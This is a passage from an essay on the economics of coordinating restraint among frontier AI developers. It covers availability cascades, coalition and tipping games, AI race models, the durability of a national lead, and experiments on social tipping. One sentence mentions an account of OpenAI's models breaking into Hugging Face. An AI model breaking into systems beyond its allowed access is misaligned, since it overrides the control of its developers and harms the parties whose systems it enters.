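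### Alarms, true and false

People can follow others for both information and approval. *Availability Cascades and Risk Regulation* (Kuran and Sunstein, 1999) uses both motives to explain how a public comes to fear something. People tend to judge how likely an event is by how easily they can think of examples, which psychologists call the availability heuristic. After a striking event, some people express alarm. Others find the danger easier to imagine, and take the alarm as evidence or go along with it to avoid disapproval, which makes the danger still more prominent. Kuran and Sunstein call this process an availability cascade, and call activists who try to start one availability entrepreneurs.

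Kuran and Sunstein mainly discuss scares that they think led to costly and misguided regulation, such as the one over Alar, a chemical used on apples. Marc Andreessen, a technology investor, calls availability cascades the most important idea he has come across in 20 years. His *Availability Cascades* opens with H. L. Mencken's remark that politicians keep the public alarmed with mostly imaginary hobgoblins.

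Kuran and Sunstein are more even-handed, writing that such campaigns "often produce social benefits" by drawing attention to neglected problems, though they sometimes do great harm. Their examples of availability cascades include both McCarthyism and the struggle for black civil rights. A cascade can amplify a true warning as readily as a false one, because repetition makes either easier to bring to mind. If OpenAI's account of its models breaking into Hugging Face set off a wave of signatures, the wave alone would not show whether the fear was well founded. The details of the break-in would be much better evidence.

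Kuran and Sunstein also describe local cascades, which stay within one region, profession or group of activists. These seem especially likely in AI, where a team working on catastrophic risk may treat alarm as normal while a product team in the same building treats it as eccentric. An engineer moving between them might feel pressure to overstate their worry in one team and hide it in the other.

### Whether a letter creates a consensus or reveals one

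Sceptics say open letters manufacture consensus, since signers follow famous signatories or give in to pressure from colleagues. Organisers reply that the letters reveal a consensus people had been hiding.

An anonymous poll taken before anyone has heard of the letter would help settle this. If most of a company's staff already favour a slowdown in that poll, the letter did not create that opinion. If signers are copying one another, anonymous support should rise after publication, mostly among those who knew least about the subject beforehand. If colleagues are pushing people to sign, more staff will sign the letter than support it anonymously.

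An experiment could separate these explanations better. Before publishing the letter, the organiser randomly splits some researchers into two groups and shows one group the names collected so far. Half of each group says anonymously whether they agree with the letter, and the other half decides whether to sign it publicly. If seeing the names changes the anonymous answers, researchers are treating the names as evidence. If it changes only the number who sign, they are responding to safety in numbers or to pressure. If people are hiding support, few will sign without seeing the names, and seeing them will raise the share who sign towards the share who agree anonymously. Pressure would raise it above that share.

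Asking signers afterwards why they signed is much less useful. Lohmann made this objection to a survey of 1,300 Leipzig residents in late 1990, in which many said they had believed their own protest could make a difference. By then they knew the revolution had succeeded, and she doubted they would have given the same answers if it had failed.

Even a good poll would show only that people sincerely agreed with a letter, not that they had reached that view independently. Researchers who have copied one another for years may still sincerely hold their opinions. To find out how much evidence their agreement provides about the danger, someone would have to ask what each of them had seen that the others had not.

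Signatures from company staff may be more informative than most, because some staff have seen test results that outsiders have not. Staff also risk more by signing, so their signatures are better evidence of conviction, though less so when their employers agree with them. After Amodei publicly endorsed pacing in September 2026, an Anthropic employee could support it at little risk, so the employee's signature was weaker evidence of conviction than it would have been a year before. The sceptics' charge is strongest against people who sign once a letter is famous and their employer approves of it, and weakest against those who signed early, without seeing who else had signed, when they could have lost their jobs for it.

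## Coalition games in which joining is costly

Signing a letter is a one-time burden for a researcher, and the burden usually shrinks as more people sign. Slowing a training run costs a developer money for as long as the slowdown lasts. Economists analyse choices like this with coalition games, in which the members of a group give something up for a benefit that outsiders also enjoy. In one such game, six developers can all sincerely endorse restraint while only three practise it.

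### A coalition that stops growing at three

Environmental economists developed these games to study pollution treaties, because no authority can force a country to sign or keep one. In *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements*, Barrett (1994) concluded that agreements without an outside enforcer achieve little. His argument depends on the idea of a stable coalition, a group that no member gains by leaving and no outsider gains by joining. A simplified version of his model shows which coalition among six frontier developers would be stable.

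Whenever one developer restrains itself, the danger falls for all six, so they each gain b. That developer also loses c in business. If k developers restrain themselves, each of them earns bk − c and each of the others earns bk.

Suppose each developer that restrains itself gives every developer, itself included, a benefit b of 1 and bears a loss c of 2.5. A developer acting alone would lose 2.5 to gain 1, so none does. Members of a coalition decide together and count the benefits to one another. Two members would each gain 2 and lose 2.5, so they would not restrain themselves. Three would each gain 3 and lose 2.5, leaving each 0.5 better off. The smallest worthwhile coalition therefore has c/b members, rounded up to a whole number, which here is three.

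| Coalition size | Each member earns | Each outsider earns | A member that left would earn |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 (members do not restrain) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.5 | 3 | 0 |
| 4 | 1.5 | 4 | 3 |
| 5 | 2.5 | 5 | 4 |
| 6 | 3.5 | none outside | 5 |

If a member leaves the coalition of three, the other two no longer find restraint worthwhile and resume full speed. Leaving would reduce the member's earnings from 0.5 to 0, so it stays. An outsider earns 3 without giving anything up and would earn only 1.5 as the fourth member, so it stays out. In a coalition of four, any member can double its earnings from 1.5 to 3 by leaving, because the other three will continue. Coalitions of five and six fail for the same reason. Full restraint would give each developer 3.5, or 21 in total, twice the total under the stable coalition of three.

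An act is a strategic substitute if it becomes less attractive when others do it, and a strategic complement if it becomes more attractive. Here joining becomes a substitute once the coalition has three members, because a fourth is not needed to sustain it.

Wide membership is also a poor measure of success in this game. If the cost of restraint, c, rises to 5.5, all six developers join, but each gains only 0.5. If c falls to 1.5, full participation would give each developer 4.5, but the stable coalition shrinks to two.

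The coalition of three survives only because its members would abandon restraint if one left. If two of them were known to restrain themselves on principle, the third could leave and earn 2. A developer that promises to hold back whatever happens therefore can no longer deter others from leaving.

Osmani and Tol point out that the model cannot explain treaties with very wide membership, such as the Montreal Protocol of 1987 on chemicals that damage the ozone layer. They describe later work that allows more than one coalition, which also changes the result for the six developers. If the three outsiders form their own coalition, each one's payoff rises from 3 to 3.5. A member that leaves either coalition causes its two partners to resume, and its payoff falls back to 3. Two coalitions of three can therefore achieve full restraint, while one coalition of six cannot. This result is fragile, since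 a seventh developer would stay outside both coalitions, but it suggests that separate American and Chinese agreements might hold where a single global one would not.

### When restraint gets cheaper as others join

A developer may lose less by slowing down as more of its rivals slow too, because its customers and investors have fewer faster-moving companies to turn to. The last company still racing may also anger regulators and lose staff.

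To represent this, suppose that restraint brings a developer a gain of b, costs it c₀ if nobody else restrains, and costs g less for each rival that does. When k others restrain, the net gain from joining them is

b − c₀ + gk

With b = 1, c₀ = 4 and g = 1, this is k − 3. A developer that restrains alone loses 3. It breaks even when three others restrain and gains 2 when all five others do, because the last holdout would lose more by racing than it would win.

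This game has two equilibria, one in which nobody restrains and one in which all six developers do. Partial restraint is unstable because each developer's tipping point is three others restraining. When three restrain, each sees only two others doing so and prefers to quit. When four do, the remaining two see four and join. Four developers acting together can therefore bring in the whole industry, whereas in Barrett's game the fourth member would leave.

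Thomas Schelling's 1973 paper *Hockey Helmets, Concealed Weapons, and Daylight Saving* analyses both situations as either-or choices that affect other people. It opens with a magazine report on ice hockey players who skated without helmets even after one of them suffered a serious head injury. Some were vain, some feared ridicule, and many believed that a helmet would put them at a disadvantage. Schelling's method, applied here, plots the payoffs from restraint and from carrying on as two lines against the number of others who choose restraint. In Barrett's game, the line for restraint is always 1.5 below the line for carrying on. In the game with falling costs, the lines cross at the tipping point, where three others choose restraint.

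Hockey players almost always favoured a rule making helmets compulsory when they voted in secret ballots, according to the Taipei Times (2005). A player could vote for the rule and skate without a helmet the next evening without contradicting himself, since the rule would bind his opponents too. A chief executive who calls for a law to slow AI while training the next model as fast as possible may be in the same position.

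Heal and Kunreuther (2011), in *Tipping Climate Negotiations*, define a tipping set as a group that can get everyone else to switch by switching together. Any four of the six developers form one. Heal and Kunreuther argue that climate negotiations are a game of this kind, whereas in Barrett's model of environmental agreements, countries have a reason to stay out. Both sets of calculations are sound, but they assume different payoffs.

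Complements can also lock people into a bad outcome. In another paper, Heal and Kunreuther connect tipping with the economist Avinash Dixit's work on entrapment, in which people join a club because others have, even though they might all prefer that it had never existed. Six developers are trapped in the same way if each races only because the others are racing.

### Which game the AI companies are playing

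An early model of the AI race gives a mixed answer. In *Racing to the Precipice* (2013), Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman let each team choose a safety level between 0 and 1. Safety slows a team down, and the team with the highest capability minus safety wins. The winner's safety level is the probability that its system causes no disaster. If no team knows anyone's capability, including its own, each chooses a safety level of

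μ/(ne), up to a maximum of 1

Here n is the number of teams, μ is how widely their capabilities vary, and e is how much a team minds a rival's victory, from 0 (not at all) to 1 (as much as a disaster). With μ and e both at 1, each team chooses a safety level of 0.5 when there are two teams and 0.2 when there are five, and the chance of disaster rises from 50 to 80 percent.

In this model, a team's best safety level rises with its rival's, but by less than the rival's does. With two teams, a team does best with a safety level of about 0.82 if its rival is at full safety, and about 0.33 if its rival takes no precautions. Each team therefore closes only part of the gap between them, and both settle at 0.5. A company that set a good example would make its rival somewhat more careful for a while, but it could not tip the race into a safer equilibrium. Armstrong and his co-authors also found that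 teams take more risks when they know more about one another's capabilities, which is a reason for inspectors to report on safety practices without revealing who is ahead.

A newer model gives a bleaker result. In *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), two players race to deploy artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people at most tasks. The first to deploy pays a fixed cost I and takes most of the prize V, while the other gets a smaller share S. The system is safe with probability π. Otherwise, both suffer damage D. Their expected payoffs are

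First: (1 − S)πV − (1 − π)D − I

Second: SπV − (1 − π)D

The damage is the same in both lines, so it cancels when a player compares going first with going second. Going first is better whenever V exceeds I/((1 − 2S)π), however large the damage. Suppose I is 54, S is 0.2, π is 0.9 and D is 1,000. The threshold is then 100. If the prize is worth 120, the first to deploy expects to lose about 68 and the second about 78, so each tries to deploy first even though both expect a loss. The paper calls this the suicide region, and argues that voluntary pauses are unlikely to work because they don't change these payoffs.

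A less gloomy reading of the same numbers is also possible. If neither player deploys, both get 0, which is better than losing 68, so a player certain that its rival would wait would wait too. This is an assurance problem, as in the game with two equilibria. It becomes harder if the prize keeps growing. Once the prize passes about 214, deploying is worthwhile even for a player with no rival. Each player then expects the other to deploy at that point and wants to deploy just before it, and the same reasoning makes the date earlier and earlier, until the prize is only 100. A pause would help most if researchers used it to make the system safer. If they raised π from 0.9 to 0.99, the players would still race, but the first to deploy would expect a small gain instead of a large loss.

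Developers who cooperate may also speed up, for example by sharing research. *A Pigouvian Matchmaker Mechanism for De-escalating the AGI Race* (2026) extends the model to any number of players and finds that such cooperation raises total expected damage unless players pay a fee for the risk they impose on others.

*Against racing to AGI* (2025) disputes the payoffs in the usual case for racing, which models the race as a prisoner's dilemma. It argues that speed makes accidents more likely, that winning may bring smaller gains than racers assume, and that racing makes an opponent more likely to race. If the last point is right, a country that holds back makes its rival less likely to race, which a prisoner's dilemma does not allow for. How much this matters depends on how closely rivals watch and imitate each other, which the paper does not establish.

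In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) describes a mechanism that would make good practices strategic complements, meaning that one company's adoption gives others more reason to adopt. He asks recruits who choose Anthropic because of a responsible practice to tell the companies they turned down. He says that once a few have done so, other companies become much more interested in the practice. He calls this the Race to the Top and believes it works best when Anthropic is in the lead.

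Amodei also concedes that being ahead speeds up the whole field. Mowshowitz (2026) presses this point in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, arguing that Anthropic induces rivals to race on capability as well as on safety. Amodei's mechanism seems plausible for practices that rivals can copy without giving up much, such as publishing risk reports. It gives much less reason to expect companies to slow down, because a company that slows to please recruits may lose the customers whose money pays them. The same six developers could therefore be playing the tipping game over evaluators and Barrett's game over speed.

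Governments can turn Barrett's game into a tipping game by penalizing those who stay outside the coalition. The Montreal Protocol, for example, restricted its members' trade in the controlled chemicals with countries that had not joined. In the example with six developers, suppose that each member of the coalition reduces every outsider's payoff by 0.6, perhaps because governments that back the agreement buy only from its members. With three members, an outsider earns 3 − 1.8 = 1.2 and would earn 1.5 by joining, so it joins. The fifth and sixth developers have even stronger reasons to join. The first three must still form a coalition without this incentive, and the calculation assumes that members lose nothing by excluding outsiders.

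### Joining the likely winner

In political science, a different explanation is that people join coalitions for a share of a prize. When parties compete for a fixed prize, such as cabinet seats, outsiders rush to join a coalition that looks likely to win. William Riker argued in *The Theory of Political Coalitions* (1962) that the members will stop this bandwagon as soon as they can. His size principle holds that, when players divide a fixed prize and know what everyone will do, winning coalitions are just large enough to win.

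Suppose any four of six parties can seize a prize of 12. If four members split it equally, they get 3 each. The two outsiders get nothing and would like to join, but a fifth member would reduce each share to 2.4, so the four refuse.

When a coalition divides spoils, outsiders want to join once it is almost complete, and members want to keep them out. Restraint reverses both motives because its main benefit, a lower risk of catastrophe, is a public good. Outsiders enjoy it too, and one developer's share does not reduce another's. In Barrett's game, a fifth member would raise the earnings of the other four from 1.5 to 2.5 each, so they would welcome it. But the fifth developer earns 4 outside and would earn only 2.5 inside, so it declines.

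A restraint coalition may also offer private rewards, such as a say in writing safety standards, public credit or better access to officials. A developer that expects a slowdown law to pass might endorse it early to influence the details. Such rewards could start a bandwagon, but they would also give members Riker's reason for keeping newcomers out. The founding members might write standards that suit themselves and burden later entrants, much as David Sacks suspected. These rewards should spread endorsements more easily than restraint, because a company can get credit for endorsing a law and keep training.

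### Promises that depend on other promises

A conditional commitment is a promise to act that takes effect only if named others, or enough others, do the same. If every developer promises to slow down after the others have slowed down, none of them ever will. They can all start together if each signs a promise that takes effect for everyone on the day the last one signs. In June 2026, Anthropic said it expected to slow if other leading developers verifiably did so, which was closer to the first wording.

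Many treaties have a minimum participation clause, which means they take effect only after a set number of countries have joined. In the tipping game, such a clause removes most of the risk of signing, just as requiring a minimum number of names does for a letter. If the agreement binds nobody until five of the six developers have signed, each signer is bound only if at least four rivals are too, and it then gains at least 1. Every developer that believes it is in this game should therefore sign, even if it doubts that the others will.

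A clause requiring all six developers to sign also seems to solve Barrett's game, provided that the members cannot easily amend it. A developer that refuses to sign prevents the agreement and earns nothing instead of 3.5. But if five have signed and the sixth refuses, the five earn nothing under the clause and could earn 2.5 each by deleting it. If the sixth expects them to do that, it refuses and earns 5. Three is the only minimum that the members would have no reason to lower, and it brings back the original stable coalition. Companies can amend a joint statement in an afternoon, so a strict clause would work better in an agreement that is harder to change.

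Members also need to know whether the others are keeping their promises. Suppose that a developer in the tipping game expects its five rivals either all to restrain or all to cheat. By joining, it gains 2 if they restrain and loses 3 if they cheat, so it should join only if it is more than 60 percent confident that they will restrain. If inspectors can expose cheating a quarter of the way through the agreed period, and the developer then resumes full speed, it loses only 0.75 and needs to be only about 27 percent confident. Good inspection can therefore make joining worthwhile even for companies that have little trust in each other.

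In Barrett's game, even the coalition of three depends on inspection. A member that leaves openly earns nothing because the other two give up, but a member that cheats in secret earns 2 because the others continue.

Amodei calls embedded evaluators the key to verifying any commitment to pace, and compares them to the supervisors who work inside banks. Karpf (2026), in *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, replies that bank supervisors are effective only because serious government penalties back them up. Which of them is right depends on which game the companies are playing. If each company wants to restrain itself as long as the others do, evaluators are enough, because the companies need only a reliable warning when someone cheats. But companies that would rather stay outside while others slow down need to face a penalty, which evaluators cannot impose.

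Verification takes longer to arrange between countries than between companies. IFP, a US think tank, recommends that Washington use its AI dialogue with China to prepare verification measures and draft joint guidelines on the risks of rapid growth in AI capabilities. This would keep cooperation possible even if neither government wants an agreement yet.

*Coordinated Pausing*, by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett, proposes that AI developers promise to pause if a model fails a test for dangerous capabilities. If one developer's model fails, all of them pause work on similar models, restrict access to those already in use, and stop publishing related research. Unlike a general moratorium, the scheme requires no sacrifice from developers until a model fails.

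The four versions of the scheme depend on different incentives. The first is voluntary and relies on public pressure to get developers to pause. Alaga and Schuett suggest that once it is widely known that some developers have paused, this pressure might reach even those that run no evaluations. Pausing would then be a complement, meaning that one developer's pause gives others more reason to pause. In the second version, developers agree among themselves to pause, but they risk breaking antitrust law, which restricts agreements between competitors. In the third, a single auditor tests every company's models and notifies the other companies of any failure, which may reduce the antitrust risk. In the fourth, the law requires both the tests and the pause, so developers in countries that pass such a law no longer choose whether to join.

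The scheme also gives developers a reason not to test for danger, since a failed test halts the company that ran it. Alaga and Schuett expect that some developers will skip evaluations, and propose whistleblower programmes and outside investigators. They do not specify how badly a model must fail to trigger a halt or which other models count as similar, and a company in second place would have a strong incentive to argue that its model was different.

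### How long a lead lasts

A coalition of companies in democratic countries may hold together and still face rivals outside it, above all in China. Amodei's limit, that democracies can slow only by as much as their lead, follows from simple arithmetic. Suppose that the coalition leads by L months and runs at a fraction f of its full speed, while its rival runs at full speed. The gap closes by 1 − f months each month, so the rival draws level after

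L/(1 − f) months

A lead of six months at half speed therefore lasts 12 months.

| Coalition's speed | Months until the rival draws level | Months of normal progress made | Delay gained, in months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full stop | 6 | 0 | 6 |
| Half speed | 12 | 6 | 6 |
| Three-quarters speed | 24 | 18 | 6 |

The delay always equals the lead. A gentler slowdown spreads the same six months over a longer period, which may help if safety researchers need time with each new model, but it does not increase the total delay.

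The formula assumes that both sides have the same top speed and keep a constant pace, that a single number can measure the lead, and that the rival neither copies the leader nor slows in response. Each assumption is disputable, and changing them can greatly alter the answer.

A rival that learns from the leader slows when the leader does. The essay *America First* argues that coordinating the pace of US AI would probably also slow progress in open models from the rest of the world. Suppose a third of the rival's progress comes from copying. When the leader drops to half speed, the rival drops to five-sixths, and a six-month lead lasts 18 months instead of 12. But Parrack (2026) warns in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* that a rival could also erase most of the US lead overnight by stealing model weights or by distilling US models (training its own models on their outputs). He considers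 this a reason to slow down, because the companies need time to improve their security.

Parrack also disputes the assumption of equal top speeds. He estimates that the US has about nine times as much AI computing power as China, and that one leading US laboratory has about 3.5 times as much as a Chinese counterpart. This may make the US laboratory's research 1.9 times as fast at equal capability. At half speed, it would still move at 95 percent of its rival's pace, and its six-month lead would last ten years. If its research were only 1.5 times as fast, the lead would last two years.

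This estimate is too sensitive to support a policy by itself. A laboratory that had been 1.9 times as fast for the past year would have added almost 11 months to its lead, yet Parrack describes the US lead in research as a few months. Chinese companies may be making up the difference by copying, or the advantage may be recent, since Parrack argues that computing power matters more as AI does more of the research. Neither explanation makes it safe to rely on a ten-year cushion.

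Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, doubts that one number can describe a lead. One country might have the better model for mathematics while the other has AI working in more factories, and a high benchmark score does not mean a country can build drones. He adds that a large US lead might make China think it was running out of time to act, and cites a warning that Beijing could act against Taiwan or disrupt US AI work before the advantage became permanent. On this view, a bigger lead could give the coalition more room to slow but also make the rival more dangerous.

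Even under the simple formula, a six-month lead is long enough for some proposals. *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026) estimates that making companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to improve later ones would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months, and that of nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five months. But Lifland thinks that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, far longer than any US lead. He therefore wants an international agreement, and would pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that the United States is serious. In terms of the formula, each month of that pause would shorten the lead by a month in the hope of persuading the rival to slow as well.

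Amodei also asked Washington not to sell powerful AI chips to China. Such limits would lower the rival's top speed and make a lead last longer, but they could also make the rival less willing to join an agreement. Within days, Stan (2026) reported in *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* that China's commerce ministry had attacked his essay. Outside the government, Sheehan and Zhuang (2026), in *What Does China Think About an AI Slowdown?*, found Chinese technology and policy circles sceptical of a slowdown, much as Americans were, but not opposed to it outright. If some of those sceptics would accept a slowdown they could verify, it is too pessimistic to assume that the rival always runs at full speed.

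## Laboratory experiments on tipping and cooperation

Whether AI developers could tip into restraint depends on payoffs that outsiders cannot observe. In a laboratory, the experimenter sets the payoffs and decides what each player can see, so researchers can test whether people behave as the models predict. Some experiments have produced tipping points almost exactly where the experimenters expected them, but in others many participants refused to change even when offered money to do so.

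### Renaming a face

In *Experimental evidence for tipping points in social convention*, Centola, Becker and colleagues (2018) recruited 194 people online and placed them in ten groups of 20 to 30. Each group saw a photograph of a face. In every round the software paired players at random, and both typed a name for the face. Each player won 10 cents if the names matched and lost 10 cents if they didn't. Players saw only their partner's choice and did not know the size of the group. Every group soon settled on one name.

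Scripted players, whom nobody could tell apart from the real ones, then began typing the same new name in every round. In five groups, scripted players made up at most 21 percent of the total, and by the last round an average of only 6 percent of the real players were using the new name. In the other five groups, scripted players made up between 25 and 31 percent, and between 72 and 100 percent of the real players adopted the new name. In one case, a single extra scripted player made the difference between failure and success.

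A player who knew what share of partners used each name would not have switched, because when a quarter of partners use the new name, the old one earns an average of 5 cents a round and the new one loses 5 cents. Centola and colleagues explain the result by people's reliance on recent experience. Their model assumes that each player uses the name they encountered most often in their last 12 rounds, and it correctly predicted 80 percent of choices. A player facing a 25 percent minority has about a 1.4 percent chance of encountering the new name in at least seven of 12 rounds. That player switches, which makes others slightly more likely to switch, and above the tipping point players switch faster than they drift back.

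In this pure coordination task, neither name was better, and players had no reason to keep the old one except that others used it. Switching cost nothing once enough partners had switched, and nobody could profit by holding out while the rest changed. The scripted players also risked no money of their own. The spread of the word "pacing" through the AI industry in 2026 resembles this experiment, but a decision to halt a training run does not, because the developer bears the cost even if every rival halts too.

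### A norm that is costly to leave

In *Predicting Social Tipping and Norm Change in Controlled Experiments*, Andreoni, Nikiforakis and Siegenthaler (2020) gave people a reason to change their behaviour but penalised those who changed first. They divided 1,020 students at the University of California, San Diego, into 54 groups, most with 20 members. In every round, each student chose blue or green and met a random partner. At first everyone earned more for choosing blue, and every group settled on it. Then, one by one, the students began to earn more for green, until all did. Everyone knew how quickly this would happen. Partners who chose different colours paid a penalty, which rose with the number of people in the group choosing the other colour, so the first students to leave blue paid the most.

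Let b be the extra amount a student now earns for choosing green, and let p be the largest possible penalty. If a share q of the group chooses green and the penalty rises in proportion, a student who stays with blue expects to lose pq², and one who chooses green expects to lose p(1 − q)². Green is the better choice once

q > 1/2 − b/(2p)

The right-hand side is the tipping threshold. If b is 14 percent of p, the threshold is 43 percent of the group, and the first student to choose green pays a penalty about seven times the gain. If b is 40 percent of p, the threshold is 30 percent and the penalty is two and a half times the gain.

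Some people will still go first if they think their example will bring the change forward. In the model, a student facing the 30 percent threshold should go first if they expect this to speed up the change by at least 1.5 rounds. At 43 percent, they would have to expect a speedup of about six rounds. The beliefs about this speedup that best fit the students' choices had a mean of 1.7 rounds and a standard deviation of 1.9. With those beliefs, more than half of the students would go first at the lower threshold and about one in a hundred at the higher one.

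| What the researchers changed | Tipping threshold | Groups that moved to green, out of six |
|---|---|---|
| Smaller penalty for a mismatch | 23% | 5 |
| Larger benefit from green | 30% | 6 |
| Nothing (the baseline) | 43% | 0 |
| Students set the penalty themselves | 40% on average | 1 |
| Poll of preferences in round 14 | 43% | 5 |
| Public information about preferences in other groups | 43% | 4 |
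| Smaller groups | 43% | 3 |
| Reward for the four who had chosen the winning colour longest | 43% | 3 |
| Faster feedback on what others chose | 43% | 1 |

The model correctly predicted the outcome in 23 of the 24 groups in the first four rows. With only six groups in each condition, small differences between the other rows mean little, but the poll probably had a real effect, since it raised the count from zero to five. The students already knew how fast preferences were shifting, so they could have worked out almost everything the poll told them. But because everyone saw the result at the same moment, the poll made it common knowledge that most of the group wanted green. An anonymous poll of an AI company's staff might do the same if the whole staff saw the result.

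Faster feedback discouraged the students who might have led the change, because it quickly showed them that most others were still choosing blue. A live signature count could similarly discourage potential early signers of a letter that starts slowly. Rewarding leaders produced a core of early movers in all six groups, but only three groups tipped. The reward did not motivate the slightly more hesitant people whom the leaders needed next.

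Students who could choose the penalty themselves set it too high and raised it over time, especially after losing money in a mismatch. They seem to have wanted to avoid the cost of the transition. A profession that punishes dissent may therefore keep doing so even after most of its members agree with the dissenters. Most of the people who went first, even in groups that changed, would have earned more if everyone had stayed with blue. They tended to tolerate risk and dislike conformity more than the others did.

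These groups faced a penalty for moving early but had no incentive to let others move instead, since a student who stayed with blue after most had left it only lost money. The experiment therefore resembles endorsing AI restraint more than practising it.

### Switching sides

Ehret, Constantino and colleagues (2022), in *Group identities can undermine social tipping after intervention*, tested whether group loyalty could stop a group from tipping even when its members would earn more by doing so. They recruited 805 Americans in 68 groups around the 2020 presidential election. Each group began with 12 players, all Democrats or all Republicans, but the researchers did not tell them this. Partners earned 200 points each if they chose the same option and 50 if they did not, with 100 points worth a dollar.

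After a group had settled on one option, the researchers changed the payoffs for a randomly chosen half of its members, so that the other option gave them 350 points whatever their partners chose. The remaining members kept their original payoffs. In about half of the groups, the buttons for the two options showed the symbols @ and #. In the rest, one button showed a triumphant Donald Trump and the other a triumphant Joe Biden. The pictures did not affect earnings.

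In the groups with symbols, about 94 percent of the players with new payoffs chose the new option, as did about 76 percent of the others, who were just following. In the groups with pictures, about 66 percent of the players with new payoffs chose it, and about 22 percent of the others. A third of the players who could have had a guaranteed 350 points turned it down for 200 at most. Fewer than half of all players in the picture groups chose the new option, even though the researchers had given half of them payoffs that favored it. These groups stayed divided, and partners often failed to match.

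All the players in these groups supported the same party, so they were resisting a picture rather than opponents in the group. Players who felt more strongly for one party and against the other were less likely to switch, but only in the groups with pictures. Ehret and colleagues had recruited people who liked one candidate and disliked the other, and had checked beforehand that one picture would appeal to them and the other would repel them. The general public would probably resist less. Even so, if a slowdown in AI came to look like the cause of one party or one company, some people who would gain from supporting it might refuse to.

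Ehret and colleagues suggest separating a choice from the identity associated with it before trying to change behaviour. For example, a CNN advertisement during the Covid-19 pandemic told viewers that a mask was not a political statement. They know of no evidence that it worked, and doubt that CNN had much credibility with conservative Republicans. Who makes the request also matters. When a council of local male leaders in Kenya's Meru District banned female genital cutting in the 1950s, people apparently saw the council members as puppets of the colonisers, and the ban seems to have strengthened people's commitment to the practice.

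### Choosing the rules of the game

AI restraint would mostly benefit people other than those who practise it, so experiments in which players pay for a shared benefit come closer to a developer's position. In Barrett and Dannenberg (2015), *Tipping versus Cooperating to Supply a Public Good*, 300 students at the University of Magdeburg played in groups of five and could choose between two games.

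The first is a prisoner's dilemma. Each player either keeps five tokens or contributes them, and each contribution gives every member of the group, including the contributor, two tokens. If all five players contribute, each ends with ten tokens, and if none do, each has five. Whatever the others do, a player ends up with three more tokens by not contributing.

The second is a tipping game in which only contributors share in the benefits. A player who refuses to contribute has five tokens regardless of what the others do. One version also pays each player ten tokens if everyone contributes, and in that version contributing is worthwhile once two others do. The other version charges contributors two extra tokens, so full cooperation pays only eight each and contributing is worthwhile only if three others do.

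Twenty groups chose between the prisoner's dilemma and the ten-token tipping game by majority vote, with every vote public, then played the chosen game for five rounds. Each group did this four times. Eleven groups chose the tipping game in the first vote, and the other nine switched to it in the second. In the first five rounds, the groups in the prisoner's dilemma contributed 21 percent of the time on average, while the groups in the tipping game quickly reached 100 percent.

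Another 20 groups could choose only the eight-token version of the tipping game as an alternative to the prisoner's dilemma, and all of them began with the dilemma. The share of players contributing in the dilemma fell from 62 percent in the first round to 5 percent by the twentieth. Ten groups eventually tried the tipping game, and each reached full contribution. The other ten never tried it, and many of their members still recommended the prisoner's dilemma afterwards. Groups that had cooperated better in the dilemma were less likely to leave it, and so earned less.

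The groups that switched may simply have been better at cooperating. Barrett and Dannenberg checked this by looking at players who voted for the prisoner's dilemma but lost the vote. Three-quarters of them earned more in the tipping game than they had in the dilemma.

Each vote worked somewhat like a conditional pledge. The tipping game went ahead only if at least three of the five players had publicly asked for it, and three contributors were enough to make contributing worthwhile for the other two, though the vote obliged nobody to contribute. In a third set of 20 groups, the researchers made everyone play both games once before any vote. Five of these groups failed to cooperate in the tipping game, which had never happened after a vote, and none of the five chose it later. Groups that voted for the tipping game may have cooperated more partly because they already expected it to succeed.

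A minimum participation clause in a treaty would similarly show each party that enough others intend to act. But the treaty would bind only the parties that signed, whereas a majority in this experiment changed the payoffs for everyone. Three of five AI companies cannot impose such a change on the other two, though a government could.

Barrett and Dannenberg also describe two experiments by Pedro Dal Bó and others in which players could vote to fine themselves. In the first, the fine applied to anyone who cheated a cooperating partner. About half of the groups voted for it, and they earned more than the rest. In the second, the fine lowered everyone's payoffs but lowered the payoff for cheating most, which made cooperation the best choice for each player. Again about half of the players supported it at first. When they could vote again before every round, only two of 20 groups were still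 refusing the fine by the end. People can evidently learn to accept a penalty that also applies to them if they can vote on it repeatedly.

Communication can increase cooperation even when it is not binding. In *Playing Against the Machine*, Anwar and Georgalos (2026) had 234 people play repeated prisoner's dilemmas, most of them against the AI model GPT-5.2. Some could not chat, some could chat before the first round of each game, and some could chat before every round. Communication was the main determinant of cooperation, and a single exchange was enough. In a repeated game, however, a player can punish a broken promise in the next round, whereas a developer that breaks its word on a training run may win before its rivals can respond.

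### An AI race for two

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) had 338 online participants run imaginary companies, each racing against one rival. In every round, both players chose between Safe development, which moved their company forward one step, and Unsafe development, which moved it one and a half steps and gave a larger immediate payoff. The race lasted at least five rounds, then had a one-in-five chance of ending with each further round. The company in front won 100 points, and tied companies split the prize. A winner could still lose everything in a setback. The chance of this rose with the share of rounds in which the company had chosen Unsafe, up to a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 percent.

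The rules made a small amount of cheating very attractive. Suppose a race lasts nine rounds and the maximum risk is 90 percent. If two companies always choose Safe, they tie and each earns 59 points. If one of them chooses Unsafe once, it wins the whole prize with a 10 percent chance of a setback, and expects to earn about 99 points. If both always choose Unsafe, each expects to earn about 7.

Fernández Domingos and Han preregistered predictions that people would choose Unsafe less often when the maximum risk was 90 percent than when it was 60 percent, and that people's general appetite for risk would predict their choices. Neither prediction held. Unsafe choices were instead associated with the rival's last move. When the companies were level and a player had just chosen Safe, the odds that the player would choose Unsafe next were about 1.8 times as high if the rival had just chosen Unsafe.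 Players who were behind also took more risks than players who were ahead, but the statistical support for this depended on how the researchers set up the analysis.

The researchers found these patterns only after their registered predictions had failed, so the patterns need testing in a new experiment. They do agree with other work. *Contagion and escalation of rule violations* reports that people broke rules much more often after seeing others break them, while seeing others obey had little effect. If AI developers behave in the same way, one company's lapse could spread faster than another's good example, which would make the race to the top that Amodei hopes for less likely.

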